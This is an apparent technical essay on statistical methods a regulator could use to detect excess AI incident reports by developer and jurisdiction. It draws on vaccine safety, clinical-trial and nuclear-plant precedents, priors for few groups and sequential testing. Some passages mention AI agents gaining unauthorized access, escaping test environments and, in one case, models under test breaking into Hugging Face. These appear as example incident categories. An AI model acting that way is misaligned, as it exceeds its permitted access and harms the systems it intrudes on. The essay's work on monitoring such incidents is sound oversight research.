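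A model that kept O/E and gave each developer, event type and jurisdiction its own effect on the ratio would detect almost no signals. Within a jurisdiction, a developer's expected counts across all event types add up to the number of reports it filed, so its overall ratio is 1 by construction. The same is true of each event type, so only the ratios for particular combinations of developer and event type can differ from 1.

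The full model has 75 free parameters but only 60 reports to estimate them from. The baseline, developer and event terms use 27 of the parameters, the pair terms 16 and the local terms 32. Five developers, five event types and three jurisdictions also make 75 cells, with an average of 0.8 reports in each. The priors allow the software to return an answer anyway, but many of the estimates would barely differ from the prior. A regulator could start with the one or two event types it chose in advance and add the others when it has several hundred reports.

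The nearest precedent comes from clinical trials. In *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues*, DuMouchel (2012) analyzed ten medically related problems in pooled data from eight studies. Each problem had its own regression with the same structure, and the model drew the treatment effects toward a common value. It also let the effect differ by subgroup, with the study as one possible subgroup, and drew those differences toward zero to limit false alarms. In the AI version, the developer replaces the treatment, event types replace medical problems, and jurisdictions replace studies.

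Berry (2012), in *Discussion of “Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression”*, uses nausea and vomiting to show why sharing information across related side effects helps. If a drug seems to increase both, the evidence for each is stronger than it would be alone, but if only nausea increases, the evidence for that increase is weaker. Berry notes that statisticians had already shared information across trials and across side effects, but that doing both at once was new.

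DuMouchel advises analysts to choose problems they suspect have a common mechanism. If the data show no common pattern, the model will estimate large standard deviations and average very little. This safeguard requires enough data to distinguish a large standard deviation from a small one, and three jurisdictions are hardly enough. The method also assumes that counts are independent given the model's terms, so it may understate the uncertainty when one patient has several related events. An intrusion that a developer reports under three laws would have the same effect. The agreement between the copies would also make C's ratio look stable across jurisdictions, so the model would pool more strongly.

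Ordinary logistic regression, like the reporting odds ratio, can give infinite estimates when a cell is empty. The priors in a hierarchical model keep the estimates finite, so there is no need to add 0.5 to each cell.

### Grouping side effects in vaccine trials

In 2004, Berry and Berry proposed the first Bayesian model that shares information among medically similar side effects, according to *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*. Their three-level model groups side effects by body system, such as the skin or the digestive system, and the body systems share a common distribution.

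*Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, a set of lecture slides by Grieve, presents results from a trial of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The control group received the chickenpox vaccine separately, six weeks after the others. The researchers recorded 40 kinds of adverse event in eight body systems. When tested individually, four had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two.

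Grieve compares two versions of the model. The simpler one assumes the vaccine changes the risk of every event at least slightly. The other, a mixture model, allows for the possibility that the vaccine has no effect on some events.

| Adverse event | Combined vaccine (148 children) | Control (132 children) | p-value | Chance of increased risk, simple model | Chance of increased risk, mixture model |
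|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 99.7% | 58% |
| Diarrhea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 98.7% | 52% |
| Fatigue | 57 | 40 | 0.17 | 95.6% | 44% |
| Crying | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 86% | 34% |
| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 97.6% | 33% |

Only irritability stands out in the mixture model. Rash falls to 58% because most other skin problems were about equally common in both groups. That may be the right correction for a chance finding, but the model could hide a real problem in the same way if it were the only one in its category. With AI incident reports, it could hide one careless developer among several careful ones.

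Crying shows the opposite effect. It affected two children in one group and none in the other, which is very weak evidence, but it is in the same body system as irritability. The mixture model therefore gives it about the same chance of being a real side effect as the measles-like rash, which affected eight children against one. Sharing information between crying and irritability is reasonable because irritable children cry. An AI regulator that put "escaped a test environment" in the same group as "gained unauthorized access" would similarly suspect C of escapes more strongly because of C's intrusions. If the two kinds of event had unrelated causes, the regulator would be suspecting C of escapes with almost no evidence of them.

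For rash, choosing between the two versions affects the result more than any plausible change in the counts would. An analyst who reported only the simple model's 99.7% would give a regulator a very different impression from one who reported 58%.

Berry, one of the model's two creators, argues that this kind of shrinkage handles multiple comparisons better than Bonferroni's correction. In a hierarchical model, data on additional side effects help to estimate how much variation is normal, whereas under Bonferroni's correction each added side effect makes the others harder to detect.

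In *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, Xia, Ma and Carlin later extended the model to rates per year of observation, which would suit AI data if developers disclosed usage. In *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) found 18 methods that use groups of side effects, 11 of them Bayesian. All 18 are for randomized trials, where analysts know how many people took each treatment. They add that an earlier review found no evidence that researchers use specialized methods for adverse events in practice, partly because few know about them.

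### Spontaneous reports about vaccines

*Identifying adverse events of vaccines using a Bayesian method* (Crooks, Prieto-Merino and Evans, 2012) is a closer match for AI incident data because it analyzes spontaneous reports. It uses reports about children under 18 from the World Health Organization's database to study digestive problems after 15 common childhood vaccines. Its model arranges these problems in a medical hierarchy so that related ones share information, instead of merging similar problems or analyzing each one alone.

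A simple analysis of 655 combinations of vaccine and problem produced 132 signals. Adjusting for age, sex, year and country where appropriate reduced these to 88. The hierarchical model then added four signals and removed three. In this database, correcting for differences between groups of reports changed far more results than sharing information did. Sharing information should matter more when counts are smaller. Even then, analysts of AI incidents should remove duplicates and account for differences between laws before fitting a hierarchical model, because the model does not do either.

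The study tests how the method changes the list of signals, but not whether the new list is more accurate, and these counts can't show whether the four added signals were real side effects. *Bayesian Learning of COVID-19 Vaccine Safety While Incorporating Adverse Events Ontology* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) later applied a similar idea to American reports on COVID-19 vaccines, because earlier analyses had ignored how adverse events are related.

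### Rare failures at nuclear plants

Nuclear safety analysts have a problem that looks much like the AI regulator's. A pump or backup generator at one plant may fail once in several years or not at all, so the plant's own record says little about its failure rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on estimating such rates, NUREG/CR-6823, includes hierarchical models for combining plants. If plant j has X_j failures in T_j hours of operation, then

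X_j ~ Poisson(λ_j × T_j)

and the failure rates λ_j come from a common distribution. A plant with no failures gets an estimate above zero, and one with an unlucky year gets an estimate closer to the industry's average. Shrinkage of this kind generally reduces the average error across all plants, but it can make the estimate worse for an individual plant that really is unusual.

This is the same model as the one for reporting ratios, with hours of operation in place of the expected count. The hours come from plant records, whereas an analyst of AI incidents has to derive the expected count from the same reports being tested. A failure rate per hour can also be interpreted directly, unlike a ratio of reporting shares. Exchangeability is easier to defend for dozens of plants, many with similar equipment and all reporting to one regulator, than for three jurisdictions with different laws.

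### Applications to AI incidents

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published hierarchical model that shares AI incident counts across jurisdictions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis in general as nascent.

The closest published work, Lambros and Wilson's *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), corrects incident counts for labeling errors. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 kinds of security risk, and a Bayesian model then estimated the true frequency of each kind. The correction was necessary because the share of correct labels ranged from 13% for one category to 93% for some others. Even after the correction, some categories' rankings were uncertain by ten places or more.

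Their data also contain a test of exchangeability. Most of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, but 342 came from a catalogue of AI controversies written more like journalism. All the hand checks used to measure precision were on the vulnerability records. Lambros and Wilson used a flat prior for the catalogue instead of sharing information on the assumption that the language models were about as accurate on both kinds of text. This made the results more uncertain but avoided relying on an untested similarity.

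Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, model how AI incidents change over time. Their data on self-driving cars contained 75 incidents over more than ten years, with none in 57% of the months. They concluded that their model and others like it could not determine the level of risk without expert judgment. They did not compare developers across jurisdictions, but their data were about as sparse as an AI regulator's would be.

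## Choosing the prior when there are only a few groups

An analyst who has dozens of groups can estimate τ, the between-group standard deviation that controls pooling, from the data. When there are only three jurisdictions or five developers, the estimate of τ depends mostly on the prior, so the prior also partly determines the results.

### Why a few groups reveal so little about τ

Suppose an analyst somehow knew each jurisdiction's true log ratio exactly, with no random error from small counts. Let s be the standard deviation of those k log ratios. If they come from a normal distribution, then

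(k − 1) × s² / τ²

follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For three groups, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.38. Solving for τ gives a 95% interval from s × √(2/7.38) to s × √(2/0.0506), or from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed value.

| Number of groups | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
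| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

In the running example, developer C's observed-to-expected (O/E) ratios for event X are 3.75, 3.33 and 2.50. Their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.21. Even if those ratios were exact, τ could be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.3. About two-thirds of jurisdictions would have ratios within a factor of 1.1 of the typical one if τ were 0.11, and within a factor of 3.7 if it were 1.3.

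The calculation assumes normality, and three values are too few to test that. If most groups are alike and an occasional one is very different, as with one careless developer among several careful ones, the interval is usually too narrow. The calculation also assumes that the groups are independent, which is not true of developers in one small table.

The ratios are imprecise because they rest on only five reports. Random error alone would typically spread the log ratios by about 0.9. Five clinical trials of a treatment for bone pain show the effect of such error. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* re-analyzes these trials and estimates τ² at 1.06, with an interval from 0.11 to 20.6. The corresponding estimate of τ is 1.0, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.5.

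Standard formulas often deal with this uncertainty badly, by returning zero. For two groups, the usual estimate is

τ² = [(y₁ − y₂)² − s₁² − s₂²] / 2

where y₁ and y₂ are the two log ratios, s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors, and negative results become zero. If each group has one report, both standard errors are about 1, and the ratios must differ more than fourfold before the estimate rises above zero. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, simulated pairs of trials with 25 patients each. When the true τ was 0.5, the formula returned zero 47% of the time, and when it was 1, a large value, 29% of the time. An analyst who took those zeros at face value would pool completely and report too narrow an interval.

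### How much the prior changes C's estimate

In the gamma version of the model, with a prior mean of 1 and shape a, the estimate is (O + a) / (E + a). A smaller shape lets the ratios vary more. Shapes of 0.5, 2 and 10 correspond to standard deviations of about 2.2, 0.8 and 0.3 in the log ratio. The table below shows the results for jurisdiction 1, which has three reports against an expected 0.8. For the last two columns, the model estimates C's typical ratio from all three jurisdictions, using the same five possible values as before.

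| Shape | Estimate, mean fixed at 1 | Chance that ratio exceeds 2 | Estimate, mean learned | Chance that ratio exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 64% | 3.1 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 34% | 2.7 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2% | 2.5 | 61% |

With the mean fixed at 1, the analyst's choice of shape determines whether the same three reports indicate a probable doubling or almost no increase. The counts are little help in choosing the shape, because the probability of seeing 3, 1 and 1 reports is 0.0011 with shape 0.5, 0.0022 with shape 2 and 0.0023 with shape 10.

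Learning the mean removes much of this sensitivity, but only because the three jurisdictions happen to agree, so strong pooling moves the estimate for jurisdiction 1 toward a high typical ratio instead of toward 1. If jurisdictions 2 and 3 had received no reports of event X from C, the estimate for jurisdiction 1 would be 2.8 with shape 0.5 and 1.8 with shape 10. Even with the actual data, the probability that C's typical ratio is at least 2 is 61%, 77% or 84%, depending on the shape.

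The choice of prior also affected the estimate in an analysis of real trials. Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes (2020), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis*, combined three trials of a treatment for a rare nerve disease. Nine of the 36 patients improved. The estimated odds ratio ranged from about 10 to 26 across 12 priors for the between-trial variation.

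### Half-Cauchy or half-normal

Statisticians once commonly used priors that they hoped would be neutral. Gelman (2006) explains in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* why these priors are not neutral here. One popular choice was an inverse-gamma distribution for τ² with both settings close to zero, such as 0.001. Small observed differences between groups are always compatible with τ = 0, and this prior rises steeply near zero, so the result depends on exactly how small the settings are. Another choice, a flat prior on τ, does not give a valid posterior with one or two groups. With three, it leaves a long tail of implausibly large values, so the model shares too little information between groups.

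Gelman demonstrates this with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test. A flat prior worked well with all eight schools in the study, but with only the first three it allowed unreasonably large differences between schools. Gelman replaced it with a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly. Its scale was 25 points, and a realistic upper limit for the standard deviation was about 100. Gelman calls such a prior weakly informative because it deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. It rules out absurd values and otherwise leaves as much as possible to the data. Gelman recommends this kind of prior over a flat one when there are fewer than about five groups.

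Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue for the half-Cauchy as the default in place of the inverse-gamma. The simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) gave slightly more mixed results. Half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, had less bias in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often.

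A prior that falls off slowly still allows some very large differences between groups. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) mostly uses half-normal priors, which fall off faster, and sets their scale according to which differences are plausible. Its calculations can be used to compare priors in terms of ratios. The last column gives the factor of the typical ratio within which 95% of groups would lie.

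| Prior for τ | Median of τ | 95th percentile of τ | Factor covering 95% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal(0.18) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Half-normal(0.5) | 0.34 | 0.98 | 3.0 |
| Half-normal(1) | 0.67 | 1.96 | 8.9 |
| Half-Cauchy(0.5) | 0.50 | 6.4 | 156 |

The same developer's reporting ratio is unlikely to be 150 times the typical one in any jurisdiction, so the half-normal seems the better starting point for AI reports. The choice of scale probably matters more than the choice of curve. In two examples, Röver and colleagues found that changing the curve made little difference if the median stayed the same, but changing the scale made a larger difference.

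Pateras and colleagues disagree with the preference for half-normal priors when events are rare. In their simulations of two, four or six small trials, a flat prior on the logarithm of τ² from −10 to 10 (τ from 0.007 to 148) gave more dependable coverage and overestimated the treatment effect less. Gelman had warned against priors of this type because the result depends heavily on the lower limit. For the smallest trials with the rarest events, every prior Pateras and colleagues tested overestimated the effect.

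### Avoiding the choice of prior

An analyst can avoid choosing a prior for τ by assuming one common ratio or by not pooling. Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, found that no method performed well when there were only two studies and their true effects differed. They suggest that a common-effect analysis, or a summary in words, may be better in that case.

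For C, pooling the jurisdictions gives a common ratio of 5/1.5, or 3.33, with an exact Poisson interval from 1.08 to 7.8, which excludes 1. Without pooling, the interval for jurisdiction 1 is 0.8 to 11, and the intervals for the other two are wider. All three include 1, so these two ways of avoiding the prior lead to different conclusions.

Even if C's true ratios differ, the common ratio, calculated from the total of five reports, still estimates their average across these three jurisdictions, weighted by expected counts. Estimating that average requires no assumption about τ, and it may be all that the three regulators need to decide whether to open a joint inquiry. The average does not show where the excess is larger or what to expect in a fourth jurisdiction, which would require a hierarchical model and therefore a prior.

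### Why zero counts need a different model

Most standard methods for combining studies first summarize each study as a log ratio with a standard error, then treat the random error as normal. Neither number can be computed when a count is zero. With one or two reports, both can be computed, but the uncertainty is skewed, so a normal distribution describes it poorly.

Zero counts are common in this kind of data. In the simulations in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (2026), which were designed to resemble published reviews of rare events, an average of 16% to 62% of trials had no events in one group, and an average of 6% to 36% had none in either.

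*Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs* (2026) advises against the usual fix of adding 0.5 to every cell because it can cause large biases. It proposes a method that combines the tables without adding anything to the cells.

The more common replacement models the counts directly. A Poisson model can handle developer E, which has no reports of event X against an expected 0.83. The probability of seeing no reports is 44% if E's true ratio is 1 and 8% if it is 3, so their absence is mild evidence against a high ratio.

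For reporting odds ratios, the counterpart is the binomial-normal model. Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, describe it for clinical trials. Applied to AI reports, with j standing for the jurisdiction, it becomes

C's event X reports ~ Binomial(C's total, p_j), with log odds of p_j = baseline_j + θ_j/2

Others' event X reports ~ Binomial(others' total, q_j), with log odds of q_j = baseline_j − θ_j/2

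θ_j ~ Normal(θ, τ)

Here θ_j is C's log odds ratio in jurisdiction j, and the separate baselines allow for laws of different breadth.

If no other developer has reported event X anywhere, the model needs a prior for θ to keep the estimate finite. Günhan and colleagues suggest a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.82, which puts the typical odds ratio between 1/250 and 250 with 95% probability. This prior carries about as much information as two extra patients in the whole data set, whereas adding 0.5 to each cell adds two patients to every trial with a zero.

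Günhan and colleagues combine this with a half-normal(0.5) prior for τ. The recent review *Second-Generation Aldosterone Synthase Inhibitors for Hypertension* uses both priors for rare side effects.

### Coverage and interval width in simulations

A good 95% interval contains the true value about 95% of the time and is narrow enough to be useful. With very few studies, methods tend to achieve only one of these.

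Intervals based on the normal distribution are too narrow because they treat the estimate of τ as exact. Using Student's t instead restores most of the coverage, but with two studies the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 12.7. Friede and colleagues combined two trials of a drug that helps prevent children from rejecting transplanted livers. Each trial had found a clear benefit, yet the combined t-based interval for the odds ratio ran from 0 to 129. Using a half-normal(0.5) prior on τ, Röver and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.16 from the same trials, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.5.

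In Friede and colleagues' simulations, the intervals from half-normal priors had good coverage as long as the true τ was in the range that was likely under the prior. With the half-normal(0.5), coverage was reasonable for τ up to 0.5 but fell considerably above that. With only a few groups, we cannot tell from the data whether the true τ is in the prior's likely range.

Seide, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, tested a wider range of methods, including cases where one study was ten times as large as the others. Coverage of both Bayesian and conventional methods fell as low as 40% in some extreme scenarios. Some of those scenarios involved unrealistically large differences between studies, but unequal sizes are a realistic concern for AI incident reports because one jurisdiction may receive most of them.

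Those simulations had few zeros, but Günhan and colleagues simulated sets of two, three or five trials in which only 0.5% to 5% of patients would have the event without treatment. They compared a model using both of their priors with one that had a nearly flat prior for θ and with maximum likelihood, which uses no priors. Maximum likelihood sometimes failed to produce an answer and was badly biased when zeros were common. The model with both priors had the shortest intervals, and its coverage was above 95% except for the most strongly protective treatment.

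The intervals were somewhat wider than they needed to be, which is safer than being too narrow. But good average performance does not mean that the data determined τ. In Günhan and colleagues' two examples, the estimates of τ were 0.30 and 0.33, close to the prior's median of 0.34, while maximum likelihood gave zero both times.

With three or four studies, the choice of method seems less critical. Felsch and colleagues found that most methods reached the intended coverage. Of these, a beta-binomial model was the most likely to detect a real effect. It lets event probabilities vary between studies according to a beta distribution and needs no correction for zeros, but it ignores which treatment and control groups came from the same trial. For AI reports, that would mean ignoring which jurisdiction the reports came from, and would risk the false signals that come from adding the jurisdictions'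 tables together.

### A procedure for a regulator

A regulator can make the dependence on the prior visible and limit the damage it does.

1. **Set the prior before seeing the counts.** The regulator should record it together with the question and the decision rule, for example "open an inquiry if the chance that the typical ratio is at least 2 exceeds 80%". Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses treatments, was developing a standard prior from its own past reports in 2020. Röver and colleagues explain that a standard prior avoids disputes once the results are known. AI regulators have the same reason to agree on one, because a developer facing an inquiry will object to any prior chosen afterwards.

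2. **Translate τ into ratios.** Few people have an opinion about whether τ is 0.5 or 1, but many could say how far apart C's true ratios in two jurisdictions might be. The median difference between two randomly chosen groups is a factor of 1.6 if τ is 0.5, 2.6 if it is 1 and 6.7 if it is 2.

3. **Justify the scale from outside evidence.** Röver and colleagues cite a large collection of medical reviews in which τ for log odds ratios had a predicted median of 0.28 and a 95th percentile of 1.16. That roughly supports a half-normal(0.5). But trials of one treatment follow similar protocols, while AI reporting laws differ in what they cover. For the rate of recovery on placebo, which trials are not designed to make comparable, Röver and colleagues chose a half-normal(1). The wider prior also seems right for jurisdictions with dissimilar laws.

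4. **Repeat the analysis with a few other priors.** Half and double the main scale are natural choices, and the prior for the typical ratio needs the same check. Röver and colleagues warn that long lists of alternative analyses lead to inconsistent conclusions, so the regulator should choose two or three in advance. It should also print the prior and posterior for τ side by side. If they are nearly identical, readers can see that the reports contributed almost nothing on that point.

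5. **Withhold any conclusion that changes between the priors.** The regulator can still publish the counts and the range of results.

Better outside evidence for the prior may become available. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) describes how to fit one model to many past analyses and derive a prior for the next. For reporting ratios, drug databases would be the natural source, because analysts could use them to measure how much the ratio for the same drug and side effect varies between countries. This evidence would not capture the differences between AI laws, but it would be closer to the regulator's problem than evidence from clinical trials.

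Under the 80% rule in the first step, the regulator would withhold its conclusion about C, because the chance that C's typical ratio is at least 2 passes 80% with shape 10 but not with shape 2 or 0.5. With the mean learned, the chance that C's ratio in jurisdiction 1 exceeds 2 stays between 61% and 70%. The regulator could therefore still report that a doubling there is more likely than not, if that also holds under other priors for the typical ratio.

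## Testing reports as they arrive against usage data

The methods so far use only reports, so each developer's result depends partly on what the others file. If the regulator also knows exposure, meaning how much each developer's agents were used, it can divide each developer's reports by its exposure to get a rate. Suppose the five developers' agents worked a total of 12 million hours during the period covered by the 60 reports. The hours below are invented and divided according to each developer's share of all reports, which keeps the expected counts the same as before.

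| Developer | Agent-hours (millions) | Reports of event X | Reports per million hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.05 to 1.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 to 2.4 |
| C | 1.8 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.90 to 6.5 |
| D | 1.4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.02 to 4.0 |
| E | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.0 |

A's rate would be 0.42 whether C had filed five reports of event X or fifty. The regulator can also compare a developer with a fixed benchmark. If it considers one reported intrusion per million hours normal, it should expect 1.8 reports from C, and the chance of five or more is 3.6%. Because that calculation uses no other developer's data, it would still work in the EU, where all the publicly known filings come from one company, and for a dominant developer, whose share of reports can never be many times its share of use.

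Rates also reveal problems that grow across the whole industry. In the earlier example, reports of agents deleting users' files rose from 8 to 32 in a year without changing any developer's proportional reporting ratio (PRR). If agent-hours doubled over the same period, the rate doubled too, and chance alone would produce a rise that large about 5% of the time. If agent-hours quadrupled, the rate did not change.

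### Which usage figures exist

AI companies' usage figures are hard to compare because some count weekly users and others count monthly users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users, while Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app. Someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly figure but in only about a quarter of the weekly ones. Google also publishes how much traffic its models handle from other companies' software, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that this traffic rose 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. An analyst who used the previous quarter's usage shares could therefore make large errors.

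The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online services to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. Pinsent Masons explains that a search engine with at least 45 million such users can face stricter rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission placed ChatGPT in that category on 31 August 2026. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI reports 185.6 million average monthly users for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier (Euronews, 2025).

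That figure would make a poor denominator for AI incidents. It covers only ChatGPT's search feature, and OpenAI warns readers not to use the figure for any other purpose. Companies also count their own users, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* notes that the Commission publishes such numbers without endorsing the companies' methods. But the law shows that a legislature can make companies file usage data regularly, and an AI regulator could ask for more suitable units.

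The right unit of usage depends on the harm. For intrusions by agents, a regulator would want the hours that agents with network access worked, broken down by month and model version. It would also need hours of internal testing, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were under test and had no customers. For emotional harm, it would want the number of conversations about personal matters. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues. If that share doubled, related harms might double too, but the total number of messages would hardly change.

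Choosing the wrong unit of usage can create or remove a signal. If C had 15% of all users but 40% of all agent-hours, its expected count would be four of the ten reports of event X, and it would file five or more by chance 37% of the time.

### What zero reports imply

If a developer's usage implies an average of m reports, the chance of receiving none is e^(−m). That chance falls to 5% when m is 3.0, so the 95% upper limit on the average is three when there are no reports. The limit is 4.7 with one report and 6.3 with two. Developer E had no reports of event X in one million agent-hours, so its true reporting rate could be as high as three per million agent-hours.

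The average across all five developers is 0.83 per million hours, so E's absence of reports is compatible with a rate 3.6 times the average. E's agents would have to work 3.6 million hours without a report before the upper limit fell to the average. The limit applies only to reported intrusions. If E detects and reports half of its intrusions, the upper limit on actual intrusions is six per million hours.

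### Ten reports and a 15% share of use

A binomial test shows whether C files more than its share of the reports of event X. If C's agents were no worse than average and everyone reported equally well, each report would have a 15% chance of coming from C. The chance that C files at least five of ten is

Σ (10 choose k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(10 − k), for k from 5 to 10, which is 0.0099.

Multiplying by five, because the regulator could have flagged any of the five developers, gives 0.049.

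The result now depends on the accuracy of the usage share instead of on C's four reports about other events, which stood in for its usage in the PRR and the reporting odds ratio. The p-value before correction is 0.033 if C actually has 20% of all use and 0.0016 if it has 10%. Duplicates matter as much as before. If three of C's filings describe one intrusion, C has three of eight reports and the p-value at the original usage share is 0.11.

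The binomial test is valid only if the regulator decides in advance when to run it. A regulator that repeats it after each new report, and flags C whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, has an 8% chance of a false alarm within the first ten reports. The chance keeps rising as more reports arrive, and if the regulator never stopped testing, it would eventually flag even an average developer.

### The test by Dai and colleagues

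In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test after every report without accumulating false alarms. They use reports of harm from one system, such as a vaccine or a bank's lending algorithm, to look for groups of people who are harmed disproportionately. These groups don't have to be demographic, and could be, for example, patients who received the same batch of a medicine. An AI regulator could likewise treat each developer's share of agent-hours as a group.

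Let μ₀ be a group's share of all use and μ its long-run share of reports. The analyst chooses a factor β and tests

- null hypothesis: μ < βμ₀
- alternative: μ > βμ₀

With β at 2, the test asks whether a developer's share of reports is more than double its share of use.

An excess of reports is not necessarily an excess of harm, and the paper connects the two through the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ. This is the probability of a report divided by the probability of harm:

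ρ = P(report) / P(harm)

Each group has its own ratio, ρ_G, calculated within the group. Mistaken reports count too, so the ratio can exceed 1. Suppose the analyst assumes that no group's ratio is more than b times the overall ratio (ρ_G ≤ bρ). Then if μ is at least βμ₀, the group's relative risk is at least β/b.

The proof takes three steps. Relative risk here means the group's risk divided by the overall risk:

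RR = P(harm | G) / P(harm)

By the definition of ρ, P(harm | G) equals P(report | G) / ρ_G, and P(harm) equals P(report) / ρ. Substituting both gives

RR = [P(report | G) / P(report)] × (ρ / ρ_G)

By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals P(G | report) / P(G), which is μ/μ₀ and therefore at least β. The last factor is at least 1/b, so RR ≥ β/b.

For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25% and the test flags a group at β = 1.75, that group's risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the overall risk. This figure is conservative because the overall risk, like the expected count in O/E, includes the group itself.

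The paper also gives a bound on the absolute risk, P(harm | G) ≥ (β − f) / (t − f). Here t and f are the rates at which harmed and unharmed members of the group file reports, each divided by the average reporting rate in the whole population. An AI regulator is unlikely to know either rate, so the relative bound is more practical.

### Two ways to test after every report

The simpler method, a sequential Z-test, counts each group's reports and flags a group when its count reaches

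nβμ₀ + c × √(2.07 × n × ln[k(2 + log₂ n)² / α])

where n is the number of reports so far, k is the number of groups and α is the chance of ever raising a false flag. The first term is the largest count the null hypothesis would predict on average. The second allows for chance, repeated looks and the number of groups. With c = ½ the guarantee holds however few reports there are, which Dai and colleagues call the finite-sample version. An asymptotic version uses c = √(βμ₀(1 − βμ₀)), which is smaller and gives quicker flags, but its guarantee holds only when reports are numerous. To prevent flags based on noise, the asymptotic version must wait for a minimum number of reports.

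The other method works like a gambler betting against the null hypothesis. For each group, the gambler starts with 1 unit of money and chooses a bet λ between 0 and 1 before each report arrives. The money is then multiplied by

- 1 + λ(1 − βμ₀) if the report comes from the group
- 1 − λβμ₀ if it doesn't

If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(μ − βμ₀), which is at most 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 50 units is then at most 1 in 50. The test flags a group when the money from bets on it reaches k/α, which keeps the chance of any false flag across all k groups at or below α. A learning rule sets λ, increasing it after reports from the group and reducing it after other reports.

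Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it remains valid if the regulator checks it after every report and stops at any point. The regulator can also rerun the test with a higher β to see how large an excess the reports support.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors now know that the vaccines raise this risk among young men. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, took each group's share of vaccinations from government data and set α at 0.1. They set β at 2, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. They replayed the 2021 reports in order and recorded how many had arrived when each test flagged a group.

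| Group and β | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18–29, β = 2 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| Men aged 18–29, β = 3 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |
| Boys aged 12–17, β = 2 | 256 (10 May) | 530 (30 May) | 241 (8 May) |

Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The tests flagged boys later, partly because regulators did not authorize vaccination for ages 12 to 15 until May. The order in which reports arrived also affected how soon a test flagged a group. In 100 random reorderings with β at 2, the asymptotic test flagged a group by the hundredth report every time, the betting test in about 80 reorderings and the finite-sample test in about 20.

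The replay is good evidence that the tests can find a real pattern quickly, but the task was easier than it was in 2021 because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. In practice, doctors would first have had to notice the early cases. Even the fastest test needed 34 reports of a single harm, more than three times the number for event X in the invented AI table.

### Applying the tests to five developers

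Dai and colleagues want reports of individual experiences with a specific system, and they exclude accident catalogues, which collect one-off, large-scale events. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) say they know of no system for collecting such individual reports in mainstream use for AI. Mandatory filings by developers fall between the two types. They concern specific companies' systems, but many describe the kind of one-off event found in accident catalogues.

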